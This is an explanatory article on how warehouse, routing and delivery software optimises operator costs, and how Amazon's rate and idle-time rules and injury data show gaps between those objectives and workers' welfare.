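# Alignment problems in warehouse, routing and delivery software

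## How software plans warehouse work, delivery routes and service

Retailers, parcel carriers and food-delivery platforms use warehouse, routing and delivery software to run their logistics. The software forecasts what customers will buy, chooses the warehouse that ships each order, assigns picking and packing tasks, plans drivers' routes and calculates the delivery date shown to shoppers. The operator is the company that runs such a system and chooses what it optimises.

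In AI safety, an alignment problem is a gap between the goal a system optimises and what the people it affects want from it. Logistics software optimises what the operator measures and pays for, such as driver hours, robot mileage and late parcels. This can harm warehouse workers, drivers, couriers and customers whose interests the calculation leaves out. The gap can arise without advanced AI, since a simple rule can ignore back injuries as easily as a neural network can.

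### From the product page to the door

Retailers decide where to place stock before customers order it. In June 2025, Amazon announced a forecasting model that predicts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day. Earlier systems relied on sales history, and the new model adds weather and holiday schedules so that sunscreen, for example, reaches Cape Cod in time for summer. JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, runs regional warehouses that supply smaller "front" warehouses. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) describes one program that selects products for the front warehouses to fill as many orders as possible, and another that sets the daily transfers to keep lost sales and transfer costs low.

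The shopper then opens the product page and sees a delivery date. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting*, report that many retailers still take such dates from static tables of each carrier's transit times, pickup windows and working days. Csizmadia (2024), in *optimising the journey of a package*, a set of slides by an Amazon scientist, describes giving a fast estimate and then fulfilling to that estimate, which makes the promised date the deadline for every later step.

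Once the customer orders, a program picks the warehouse and the carrier. The simplest method is greedy assignment, which sends each order to whichever warehouse can deliver it soonest. Amazon uses a more elaborate program named CONDOR, which decides how to split an order into shipments, which warehouse sends each one and how to group the shipments into van routes. Amazon Science's *The science behind grouping package deliveries* explains that five or six hours may pass before the warehouse starts on an order, and that CONDOR may reassess the order three or four times in that period. If a neighbour orders something in the meantime, the plan can change so that one van serves both houses.

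A warehouse management system tracks stock and assigns each storing, picking and packing task. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, wheeled robots carry shelves to workers who stand at fixed stations. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) describes the program that plans the picking. The program selects enough orders from the backlog for some tens of minutes of work, then decides which shelves to fetch, which items to take from each and which station receives them. The warehouse carries out only the first minute of this schedule before the program runs again with new orders, more than a thousand times a day. The program minimises the distance that robots travel per item, subject to due times, a target flow for each type of shipment and a requirement to keep pickers supplied with work. The target flow is separate from the hourly rate that Amazon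 expects of an individual worker.

Other programs plan how many people work at those stations. Amazon plans labour week by week for more than 100 sortation centres in North America and over 100,000 workers a year, according to *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, a page from its cloud-computing arm, AWS. It is also piloting a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busy ones. Internal documents project that the tool will save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon says that the figures are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models, and that managers stay in charge. In late 2025, Amazon introduced Project Eluna, an AI agent that helps managers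 anticipate bottlenecks, at a Tennessee warehouse. The company planned to use it for sorting first and "eventually" for ergonomic job rotation.

At the delivery station, a routing program divides the day's parcels among vans and orders each van's stops. Meal orders can't be planned into routes each morning, so dispatch software picks a courier as each order arrives. Google's *Plan efficient routes for your fleet* advertises the company's Route Optimization product for this purpose. The product can choose the best available driver and add the new pickup to that driver's route. Food platforms usually also give the courier a time limit.

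Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, rate or discipline workers. The term dates from 2015, when researchers applied it to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, although computers were already directing factory labour in the 1970s. Task assignment, load balancing and dispatch are clear examples. Stock placement and the delivery promise deal only with goods and dates, but they determine how much work each building gets and when its orders must leave.

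### Fixed rules, classical optimisation and learned models

These programs are of several kinds, and one decision often combines them. Some, such as transit tables, are fixed rules. Amazon's first robotic picking program was also largely rule-based. It chose orders strictly by due time and accounted for robot travel only afterwards. Amazon redesigned it in 2015, and Allgor and colleagues report that the new version cut robot travel per item by 62% and the number of robots needed by 31%.

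Routing is mostly classical optimisation, in which engineers specify a quantity to minimise and the limits a plan must meet, and an algorithm searches for a good plan. CONDOR combines mathematical optimisation, local search and vehicle-routing solvers. Google says its routing product uses algorithms from operations research, the branch of mathematics for such planning.

Learned models mostly supply forecasts of what people will buy, when a parcel will arrive or where robots will jam. *DeepFleet* (2025) presents four model architectures that predict how Amazon's warehouse robots will move, as groundwork for future coordination software. An optimiser can then use a forecast to make decisions. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, estimate the probability of each delivery day for every pairing of warehouse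 and carrier. Their optimiser compares the options by shipping cost plus penalties for early and late arrival. In a simulator of JD.com's operations, the optimiser's total cost was 7.1% lower with the best of their forecasts than with an older forecast, and late deliveries fell from 5.7% to below 4.0%.

Whether a system is an optimiser or a learned model affects how an outsider can check it. An engineer enters the costs and limits in an optimiser as explicit numbers, which a regulator with access could read. A learned model draws its patterns from past records, so last year's working pace can shape this year's plan without anyone choosing it as a standard.

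### The routing problem in one formula

The vehicle routing problem is to choose which vehicle serves which stops, and in what order, at the lowest cost. There are usually too many possibilities to try them all. Amazon Science counts more than 300,000 possible routes through ten destinations and more than 87 billion through fifteen, so practical programs look for a good plan that they can find in time, not necessarily the best one.

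A basic version for a delivery company makes the cost of drivers' time plus the penalties for lateness as small as possible, without running any route past the end of a shift or loading any van beyond its capacity:

minimise Σₖ w·Tₖ + Σᵢ p·max(0, aᵢ − dᵢ)

subject to Tₖ ≤ H and Lₖ ≤ Q for every route k

Here Tₖ is the length of route k in hours and w is the cost of a driver's hour. The van reaches stop i at time aᵢ, and dᵢ is the promised time. The penalty for each hour of lateness is p, and there is no penalty for arriving early. H is the length of a shift, Lₖ is the load on route k and Q is the capacity of a van.

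The sum in the first line is the objective function, which the program minimises. The limits in the second line are constraints, which the program may not break even to reduce that sum. Researchers and vendors use the same structure. *A Policy Decomposition Framework for Dynamic Order Fulfillment Operations* (2026) minimises vehicle travel time plus a penalty for lateness, with each deadline set a fixed time after the customer orders. Google's *Cost model* includes a cost per vehicle hour, which it illustrates with a driver's pay of $27. Google's technical reference for the product includes a lateness charge of the same form as the one above, and optional limits on route duration and load.

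Moving a requirement from the constraints to the objective can change the plan considerably. In Google's *Example* on time windows, a van costs 40 units an hour and 10 per kilometre, and skipping one parcel costs 20. Two other deliveries fall at around 18:00, while this parcel has a strict window from 21:00 to 21:30. The optimiser skips it because keeping the van out for several more hours costs more than 20. Google then softens the windows, allowing delivery before 21:00 at a penalty of 2 units per hour early. The van now delivers the parcel at 18:07, nearly three hours before the customer's preferred time, and the total cost falls from 81.28 to 64.80.

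Most numbers in such a model are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what someone cares about. Minutes of lateness, for example, stand in for a customer's annoyance. Allgor and colleagues describe a wall of shelves that holds part-picked orders and must not fill up. They call the time between an order's first and last pick "a reasonable proxy" for how long the order occupies its shelf.

Suppose that a plan also causes some quantity h of harm, such as strained backs. If the objective has no term for h, the total is the same however large h is, so the program will choose a plan with any amount of extra harm if it saves one cent. A constraint could still prevent the harm, sometimes by accident, as when a shift limit also limits fatigue. Allgor and colleagues list a goal and limits for the picking program that cover robot travel, flow rates, shelf time, idle pickers and due times, but not strain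 on the picker. Amazon may deal with strain elsewhere, through workstation design or staffing, but this calculation does not favour the gentler of two schedules.

Default settings matter for the same reason. Google's optimiser protects deliveries by default, but not drivers. If a customer sets no penalty for skipping a shipment, the shipment is mandatory. If the customer sets no break rule, routes have no breaks, and a vehicle with no load limit is treated as having unlimited capacity. Operators can fill in all these fields, and Google also offers an option to balance workloads across drivers.

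### An invented example: 92 routes or 100

In this invented example, a delivery station has 18,400 parcels to deliver in one day, each to a different stop. It can use 92 routes of 200 stops or 100 routes of 184, and each route costs $250. A program that counts only route costs picks 92 routes, because they cost $23,000 rather than $25,000. But suppose the 92-route plan adds 0.05 expected injuries a day, or one every twenty working days, and each injury costs $50,000 in treatment, lost earnings and disruption. The expected cost of injuries then rises by $2,500 a day, which makes the 92-route plan $500 more expensive overall.

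| | 92 routes of 200 stops | 100 routes of 184 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Route cost | $23,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of added injuries | $2,500 | $0 |
| Total | $25,500 | $25,000 |

The choice reverses, but the margin is thin and depends on two estimates. With 0.05 added injuries a day, the plans break even at $40,000 per injury, and with injuries at $50,000 each, they break even at 0.04 a day. Both numbers are hard to estimate. One added injury every twenty days will rarely show up in a comparison of two days, while the $2,000 saving is visible every evening.

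The result also depends on who pays for injuries. If the operator bears only $20,000 of each injury and the worker or the public bears the rest, the 92-route plan costs the operator $24,000 and is again the cheaper plan for the operator, even though it costs more in total. A constraint, such as a cap on stops per route, avoids the need to put a price on injuries. With a cap of 190 stops, the station needs 97 routes, which cost $24,250, but someone has to choose and defend the cap.

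Software can reduce the number of delivery routes without making drivers work faster. Amazon tested the CONDOR routing method by running it in one group of cities and not in another, and found that it needed about 0.5% fewer routes. The method works largely by grouping neighbouring deliveries, which cuts driving. Whether drivers benefit depends on how the saved time is used, and software designed to minimise the number of routes will tend to fill it with more stops.

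### Where the harm comes from

Conflicts of interest, faulty measures and feedback can each cause harm, and each calls for a different remedy. A single system can have all three problems.

In a conflict of interest, the operator wants something that workers or customers do not. The 92-route plan is an example if the operator avoids most of the cost of injuries. Amazon's rate and idle-time rules for warehouse staff may be another, as may slower delivery to particular neighbourhoods. In such a conflict the program does what the operator intended, and a better algorithm would only do it more thoroughly. Change has to come from outside the program, through a law, a court, a union agreement or a decision by the operator to accept a higher cost.

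A faulty measure also hurts the operator. The retailer in the 2026 study by Ye and colleagues relied on a rule-based estimate that predicted the right delivery day for 49.5% of orders but identified only 3.8% of late deliveries, the ones a retailer most needs to know about. A learned forecast, combined with a decision rule that weighted late errors more heavily, identified 79.4%. Operators have every reason to fix such faults once they notice them, so better data and models help most in these cases.

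Feedback arises when a system reacts to its own past effects. Greedy assignment can cause it even though each choice looks right when the program makes it. *Improved Speed via Regional Fulfillment* (Hathcock, Ravi and Sinha, 2026) models a single product and customers spread evenly along a line that takes one day to travel. One warehouse stands at the left end and another 0.4 of the way along, and each can fill half the orders. More customers live nearer to the second warehouse, so greedy assignment overloads it. A backlog builds up there until customers on the far right would wait equally long for either warehouse, and the average wait settles at 0.5 days. If each warehouse serves only its own half of the line, the average wait is 0.3 days. Sinha works at Amazon, which has divided its American network into regions. *Regionalize and Scale*, by Sinha, Agte and colleagues, presents that design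 as faster and cheaper.

People can also be part of the loop. In Csizmadia's account of Amazon, fast delivery estimates lead customers to expect even faster delivery. Similarly, when a platform calculates time limits from couriers' past trips, couriers who hurry to meet a limit record faster trips, which can make the next limit shorter.

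## Amazon's rate and idle-time rules in United States warehouses

Amazon's American warehouses have a feedback loop much like the one for couriers. Amazon records how fast people stow, pick and pack, sets a target based on their recent speeds, and disciplines some of those who fall furthest behind. Workers who hurry to avoid discipline then raise the speeds used to set the next target.

The fullest account of these rules is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), from the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The committee's majority staff wrote it under the chairman, Bernie Sanders, so it does not speak for the Republican members. Over 18 months the staff interviewed 135 current and former workers, who supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training material for first-aid staff, and no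 emails. The committee did not subpoena the company. Staff blamed political headwinds, according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, an article on the website of Sanders's office. The workers chose to come forward, so their accounts are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

Two Amazon documents from 2020 explain how the rules work. Stephens (2020), *Declaration of Alexsis Stephens*, is a sworn statement by an Amazon human resources director in a lawsuit over JFK8, the company's warehouse on Staten Island. Amazon (2020) is a letter to three members of Congress in which the company answered questions about its warehouse in Fall River, Massachusetts.

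### Rate and takt time

Workers at a station scan each item they handle, and the software counts their scans per hour. Amazon compares this actual rate with an expected rate for the job. According to Stephens, before the pandemic Amazon set the expected rate at the 25th percentile of workers' rates over the previous five weeks, a speed that three-quarters of them already reached. It reset the expected rate at least once a quarter, and sometimes every week in busy seasons.

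Workers in robotic warehouses told the Senate staff that they were expected to stow up to 350 items an hour, which means placing them on the robots' shelves, or to pick as many as 450. Seven stowers reported rates from 220 to 350, and three of the four pickers reported 350. Four workers on SmartPac, a machine that heat-seals envelopes, reported 500 or 600 an hour. A photograph of a warehouse whiteboard supports their accounts, with 600 written beside SmartPac and 250 beside small boxes. At 600 an hour, a worker seals an envelope every six seconds and 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

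Rates vary widely by job and building. Amazon told the senators that its targets at Fall River were 21, 31 and 36 items an hour for three types of picking.

Manufacturers use "takt time" for the pace that meets customer demand, but at Amazon it is the number of seconds between one scan and the next. At many Amazon stations, a timer on the screen resets to zero after each scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over his shift, and another had to average seven. A former packer near St. Louis showed the committee a card that divided her job into steps and allotted seconds to each. She said she had 37 seconds to pack a box, whether it held one item or thirty, and had to pack 80 boxes an hour.

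At these speeds, workers would meet their hourly targets in less than an hour. Eighty boxes at 37 seconds each take about 49 minutes. A stowing checklist that a manager gave the committee pairs 250 items an hour with a takt time of 12 seconds, which comes to 50 minutes. The remaining ten minutes could be an allowance for interruptions, but the worker with the 13-second target said that restroom trips, machine faults and conversations with colleagues all counted in his average. If so, to make up for five lost minutes he would have to work at 12 seconds an item for an hour, handling 300 items.

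### Dashboards, audits and games

Managers can track workers' rates and idle time during the shift. One worker gave the committee a spreadsheet with a single day's data for one warehouse, and its internal references suggest that managers at more than 60 sites use the same file. It lists each worker's units per hour and share of time on task, and it feeds a dashboard that compares the warehouse with goals from Amazon's corporate systems. Another worker said the managers' screen shows a bar for each person, which is grey during normal work and turns blue when that person is off task.

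In at least several warehouses, junior managers must then "audit" the slowest people on their shift. A program named Apollo lists the audits due that day. The manager asks the worker to state the rate and takt time from the last shift and the goal for this shift, then enters the worker's current speed. For a different job, the manager times each step and records whether the worker needs less than a second to read the screen. One junior manager said that her superiors would blame poor results on missed audits. She also felt uneasy about pushing someone who might be having a bad day. The committee could not establish how many warehouses run these audits.

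Many stations also offer computer games in which workers advance by completing tasks faster, with leaderboards that include other buildings around the country. In its reply to the report, Amazon says that the games are voluntary and denies that they exist to make people work faster. That denial is hard to reconcile with the audit software that a manager showed the committee. The software requires her to check that the games screen is on and not frozen, and credits workers who play with a 20% rise in productivity over time. That figure may overstate the games' effect, because quick workers may be more inclined to play, but it still gives managers a reason to want the games running.

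Some Amazon warehouses have offered prizes for speed, from vending-machine coins to extra unpaid time off. Amazon's policy on gifts forbids prizes that encourage employees to work faster, but workers posted notices of such contests online as late as June 2024.

### From a slow week to dismissal

Amazon told the committee in 2024 that it compares each worker's weekly speed with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The comparison covers entry-level workers who have spent at least five hours on that job in the week and at least 160 hours with the company. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline ends in dismissal.

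Stephens describes the steps in between, as they stood in early 2020. A computer system generated a proposed warning for each worker in the bottom 5%. Workers did not see these proposals, but they could look up their own standing at kiosks in the warehouse. Managers reviewed the proposals weekly and, according to Stephens, often dropped them. Before issuing a warning for low speed, a manager had to hold a "seek to understand" conversation about the reasons.

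The software therefore ranks workers and drafts proposals for discipline, and a manager decides whether to act on them. This safeguard works only if managers have the time and freedom to be lenient, but the junior managers who spoke to the committee described pressure to be strict. Workers also feel pressured by the ranking, and they don't know which proposals their managers have dropped. An internal Amazon report from October 2020 linked discipline over speed and quality to workers' "stress and fear of being terminated."

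### Idle minutes and the restroom warning

Amazon has a separate rule for gaps in the work. In 2020, its software added up every unplanned gap of more than five minutes between scans, excluding paid breaks, and recorded the total as "time off task". Workers with a total above 30 minutes in a shift could be disciplined.

Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), an undated guideline for managers at JFK8 that the campaign group Foxglove posted in 2023, sets out the penalties:

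| Time off task in one day | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 30 to 59 minutes, first time in twelve months | First written warning |
| 30 to 59 minutes, with a first warning already on file | Final written warning |
| 60 to 119 minutes | Final written warning |
| 30 minutes or more, with a final warning already on file | Dismissal |
| Two hours or more | Dismissal |

The guideline and Stephens's declaration differ on who faces these penalties. According to Stephens, only the worker with the most idle time in each job on each shift was at risk, and a manager who accepted that worker's explanation did not move on to anyone else. Under the guideline, each manager looks for a "top offender" and may move on to the worker with the next most idle time if the first has a good reason, such as a labour-tracking error. The two documents may describe different periods.

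Stephens acknowledged that the system did not automatically exempt restroom trips, but said that managers knew not to discipline people for them and that the 30-minute limit made a warning unlikely. A spreadsheet of disciplinary actions that Amazon gave the committee includes a case in which a worker was warned after such trips. The worker, at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, had 48 minutes of idle time between 7:30 and 12:10 on 22 December 2023 and said it came from several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, which left 34 minutes, and issued a first written warning.

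The manager accepted the walk as a valid reason for idle time, but not the time inside the restroom. If the manager had excused five more minutes, the remaining idle time would have fallen below 30 minutes, the threshold that a worker at another site also gave the committee. The warning does not mention speed, so nobody had to show that the worker had fallen behind on the day's work. Idle time is a poor measure here of whether someone is avoiding work, which is presumably what Amazon wants to know.

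The same spreadsheet shows two cases in which a manager brought up a worker's idle time more than ten days after it occurred. Few people could account for a particular half hour by then. One worker told the committee they carry a notebook to keep track of their time, and another keeps a timer running on a watch. Several said they were afraid to use the restroom.

A more recent dispute concerns workers who need extra breaks. Labor Notes' *'Delay, Deny, Discipline' Is Amazon's Real Pregnancy Policy, Workers Say* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a pregnant picker in Rochester, New York, alleges that she asked managers many times for a seat and more restroom breaks, and that a manager refused the seat because she had no formal accommodation. Her allegations concern medical accommodation more than the idle-time rule itself, but where the software grants no automatic exemption, a worker with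 a medical need depends on a manager to enter one.

### The slowest five percent

Among 100 workers, five are in the slowest 5% however fast everyone works. Suppose 100 people in a warehouse do the same job at 201, 202, 203 and so on up to 300 items an hour. If the worker who handles 230 stays at that rate while the other 99 speed up by 15%, that worker goes from 30th slowest to slowest.

| Items an hour | Before | After the others speed up |
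|---|---|---|
| Fifth-slowest worker | 205 | about 235 |
| Expected rate (25th percentile) | 226 | about 259 |
| The worker who does not change | 230 | 230 |
| That worker's place | 30th slowest | slowest |

The worker has gone from comfortably safe to last without changing pace. No speed is permanently safe under such a rule, because the cut-off moves with the group. Workers might all prefer to keep the old pace, but each is a little safer going slightly faster than the rest. If they all speed up, nobody's rank improves, and Amazon gets more items per hour and still has five people to review.

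Dismissing slow workers also raises the 25th percentile. If Amazon removed the five slowest people in the original group and nobody else changed pace, the percentile would rise from 226 to 229. New recruits, who tend to be slower, would lower it again if Amazon included them in the calculation.

In its 2020 letter, however, Amazon wrote that it took action only against workers who were near the bottom and also missed their target. Under that rule, nobody faces action if everyone reaches the target, which stays fixed until the next reset. Each reset removes this protection, since a new 25th percentile normally leaves about a quarter of the group below it again. How quickly the target ratchets up therefore depends on how often Amazon resets it. Resets were usually quarterly in 2020, but in its reply to the Senate report, Amazon says that expectations now reflect what a site's team achieves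 "in any given week", with adjustments for the season.

Another condition could matter far more. An internal Amazon report from August 2020 shows that the system then picked out bottom performers only if their actual rate was 50% of the expected rate or less. In the invented warehouse, half the expected rate is 113 items before the change and about 129 after it. The slowest person handles 201 items before and 230 after, so nobody would get a warning. A worker handling 230 items would come into range only when the expected rate reached 460. With this condition in force, the rule affects people who have almost stopped or whose station has a problem, and the ratchet poses little danger to anyone working steadily.

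The committee could not find out whether the condition still applies. The evidence from 2020 also leaves unclear how lenient it was in practice. The same internal report includes a chart of write-ups from January 2019 to July 2020, in which speed is by far the most common reason until Amazon paused discipline for speed in March 2020. If the 50% condition already applied throughout that period, many people fell below it. Stephens mentions only "certain other criteria" that a worker in the bottom 5% had to meet, and Amazon did not mention the condition in its letter to the senators.

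Amazon can also lower a target. It told the senators that packers at Fall River complained in 2019 that their targets were too high for the size of the products they received, and that it adjusted the targets after its data confirmed this. That year it also exempted some stowers from speed warnings because full bins were slowing them down. Fatigue that builds up evenly across a team would be harder to see in such data than a problem with products or bins, because no worker falls behind the others.

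### "No fixed quotas"

In response to criticism of these rules, an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg Law for *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* (2024) that the company has no fixed quotas and judges individuals over a long period in relation to how the whole site performs. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon said it asks workers only for what "the vast majority of them are showing us is doable." It told the committee that it dismisses very few people under the speed rule.

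Amazon's targets are not fixed, as the committee itself accepts. They vary by building, season and job, and they change even for one job in one warehouse. The committee regards the distinction between these targets and fixed quotas as semantic, because workers still have a number to meet and face discipline if they miss it. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2020) made the same point four years earlier, describing Amazon's targets as quotas "simply rebranded with company-specific lingo." Whether a peer comparison legally counts as a quota depends on each state's definition.

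The 25th percentile of workers' speeds would be a good proxy for a reasonable pace if people chose their speed freely. Amazon's workers have a timer running on the screen and a ranking that determines who gets a warning, so the system influences the speeds used to judge whether its rate is reasonable. The fact that most workers meet the rate under those conditions does not show that they can keep it up for years without injury, a question Amazon's internal studies examined.

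The claim about dismissals has some support. Between 1 January and 21 October 2020, Amazon dismissed two people at Fall River for missing speed targets, out of about 3,800 who had worked there that year. But it had suspended speed discipline for 203 of those 295 days, so the figure is weak evidence about a normal year. Over the same period, it dismissed 25 people there under the idle-time rule, for time off task. Neither number includes people who resigned after a warning.

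Amazon also objects that the committee's 135 interviews cover about 0.018% of its frontline staff, and that it cannot investigate anonymous accounts. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how most workers feel and of the higher reported rates, but not of the restroom warning, the 50% condition or the chart of write-ups, which all come from Amazon's own files. Amazon could answer many of the open questions by publishing its current targets and the number of warnings it issues.

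### Changes since 2020

Amazon suspended discipline for slow work for part of 2020. An Amazon team found that managers wrote more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety during the suspension, and some had apparently replaced one kind of discipline with another. When Amazon resumed speed discipline on 7 October 2020, it limited this to the slowest 3% of workers, down from 5%, and lowered the targets to allow time for hand-washing and cleaning. By 2024, the figure it gave the committee was 5% again.

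In June 2021, Dave Clark, then the head of Amazon's consumer business, announced that the company would average time off task over a longer, unspecified period. He wrote that the measure was mainly meant to reveal faulty tools and processes, and only secondarily to identify underperforming workers. By 2024, Amazon was using the term "unknown idle time" for a total of at least 30 minutes away from the workstation software without a valid reason, as well as for inactivity while logged on. "Time off task" began after an hour of unknown idle time. The DuPont warning came two and a half years after Clark's announcement and concerned a single morning. Averaging evidently did not protect that worker, perhaps because Amazon applied it only to time off task.

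In 2026, Amazon agreed to withdraw attendance penalties from workers who had taken part in lawful strikes and to restore their unpaid time off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Restore Time Off Deductions for Striking Workers* (2026). The settlement followed a labour judge's ruling against the company's leave policy and did not cover rate or idle time.

A dispute over staffing software may matter more for the pace of work. Amazon had said that managers stay in charge when they use its tool for moving people between tasks. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes managers who ignored or disabled such tools. The managers complained that the software missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. Amazon concluded that recommendations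 would not change the managers' behaviour and made "hard enforcement" its goal for 2026. These tools assign staff and do not issue warnings, but Amazon defends its disciplinary rules by saying that managers know the circumstances and can overrule the computer, and in staffing it is trying to reduce that freedom.

### Other warehouse operators

Marc Wulfraat, an industry consultant, told Bloomberg Law that warehouses have closely measured work for decades, but that Amazon has "put it on steroids" through monitoring technology and partial automation. Clark wrote that many logistics and manufacturing sites have policies similar to Amazon's time off task rule, without naming any. Walmart and TJX, two other large warehouse operators, did not answer Bloomberg Law's questions.

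KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that California's labor commissioner contacted more than 1,000 employers while enforcing the state's quota law and gave those who were breaking it a chance to correct their practices. She said that Amazon "declined to engage." Other employers evidently had quotas covered by the law, but the report does not establish whether any of them rank workers against one another.

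Unionised warehouses often set rates differently. Wulfraat said that their standard practice is already to consult worker representatives and an outside expert, such as an industrial engineer, on a reasonable speed. The resulting standard can also be too high, but it changes when someone measures the job again or negotiates a new figure, and a worker who meets it does not fall behind just because colleagues speed up.

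## Does speed cause injury? Amazon's internal studies and the Washington State trial

Between 2020 and 2022, Amazon's own analysts studied whether the company's work rates injure people and came to opposite conclusions. Washington State's workplace regulator brought the same question before a judge, who dismissed the state's case in 2024.

Most of the injuries in dispute are musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs), which affect muscles, tendons, joints or nerves and often come from repeated movement. Amazon says MSDs make up more than half of its recordable injuries, the ones that need more than first aid and that American employers must log. An MSD usually builds up over weeks or months, and nobody can trace it to a single pick. So the evidence has to come from comparing groups of workers, and those groups differ in many ways besides speed.

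### Injury rates and their comparison groups

An injury rate is the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. The rates below come from *Failure to Deliver* (2025) by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions and a long-standing critic of Amazon. But anyone can check the centre's calculations, because it used files published by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The rates cover Amazon's American warehouses and delivery stations, but not drivers who work for its contractors.

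| Year | Injured worker stayed off work | Injured worker moved to light duty | Other | All recordable injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

In 2021, Amazon set a goal of halving its injury rate by 2025, to about 3.3. A year before the deadline, the rate was still 6.0.

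Amazon often highlights the fall in its rate of injuries that keep people off work. That rate more than halved between 2020 and 2024, but the rate of injuries that put people on light duty rose by almost as much, so the combined rate fell only from 5.9 to 5.7. Apparently many injured workers who would have gone home in 2020 did easier tasks in 2024. That may well be better for them, but it makes the off-work rate a poor guide to how many people get hurt.

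The newest figures come from Amazon, which reported that the recordable rate in its American warehouses fell by 16% in 2025, to 39% below its 2019 level, while the off-work rate did not change. The union coalition put the 2024 rate for Amazon's warehouses alone at 6.2, and a 16% fall from that gives about 5.2. A 39% fall from the Senate committee's 2019 rate of 9.0 gives 5.5. By either calculation, the improvement is real and larger than in any recent year.

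How bad a rate of 5 or 6 is depends on the comparison. For 2023, four rates for warehouses were in circulation:

| Group of warehouses, 2023 | Recordable injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.5 |
| Warehouses with 1,000 or more workers | 5.4 |
| All warehouses, including Amazon's | 4.8 |
| All warehouses except Amazon's | 3.7 |

Amazon compares itself with large warehouses because, it says, the buildings it includes have 1,400 employees on average. The Senate HELP Committee objects that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses had more than 1,000 workers in 2023. Both statements can be true, since a few very large buildings can raise the average. A more serious objection is that Amazon employed nearly 80% of everyone who worked in warehouses of that size, so its benchmark consists mostly of Amazon. Critics exclude Amazon from the comparison group, which is a better way to compare a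 dominant company with its peers. But their group includes buildings that move full pallets as well as buildings where workers pick single items by hand, so the gap between 6.5 and 3.7 reflects differences in the work as well as in the pace.

Amazon does better in the courier category, where it reports its delivery stations. Its 2023 injury rate there was 6.3, against an industry average of 9.7. That average includes carriers that employ their own drivers, whereas most of Amazon's drivers work for contractors and are not counted in its figures. The Strategic Organizing Center also says that Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehouse category to the courier category in its 2021 filings, with no visible change in the work.

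The recorded numbers may also be too low. Employers need not report an injury that gets only first aid, and dozens of workers told the committee that Amazon's on-site clinics delayed sending them to a doctor. In January 2024, OSHA told Amazon that a worker's tenth or thirtieth visit for the same injury cannot count as first aid. Amazon denies hiding injuries and says that an OSHA investigation into its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

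### Prime Day and the holidays

Amazon's injury counts rise when orders do. The Strategic Organizing Center counted 1,032 injuries that led to time off or light duty in the week of Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. The year's highest count, 1,043, came in the week of Cyber Monday in early December. These counts are not adjusted for hours worked, so part of the rise comes from extra staff and overtime.

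A rate corrects for this, and the Senate HELP Committee's *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024) includes an internal Amazon graph of weekly rates. During Prime Day 2019, the graph shows just over 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers and almost 45 injuries of all kinds, including bruises and small cuts. Weekly rates like these are normally scaled up to a full year, so 45 per 100 means less than one injury per 100 workers in the week itself. The committee misread the rate when it wrote that 45 per 100 is nearly half of Amazon's warehouse workers.

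The committee also compared the recordable rate with an industry average of 4.8. Amazon's rate for all of 2019 was 9.0, so the increase in recordable injuries at Prime Day was fairly small. Still, the graph peaks at Prime Day and in the holiday season, and staffing may be part of the reason. From early May to late June 2021, in the run-up to that year's Prime Day, Amazon met 71% of its hiring target.

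Amazon draws the opposite conclusion from its longer record. Over five years its deliveries got faster while its injury rate fell, which it says would not happen if speed caused injuries. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping stock closer to customers and to fewer steps in the delivery process. If that is right, deliveries got faster without workers having to speed up, so we can learn little from the trend about what happens when workers do speed up. Testing that requires data on the workers' own pace.

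### Project Soteria

Amazon began to analyse such data because injuries in its warehouses fell unexpectedly in mid-March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, to 40% below 2019 levels. The company set up Project Soteria, a study by several teams, to find out why injuries had fallen and how to keep them down. The Senate HELP Committee obtained some of the project's reports but not the earliest, so parts of this account come from later documents that refer to those.

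The Soteria team analysed more than 4 million data points on the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, and tested which of 42 variables explained the drop. The number of orders, the number of items each worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted were most strongly linked to injury. Workers who had been injured before were also more likely to be injured.

In early March, Amazon stopped monitoring rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. Two weeks later, it paused the automatic warnings for slow work. The team concluded that the pause had helped reduce injuries. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work. The team also estimated that every 15 additional hours of flexible time off lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

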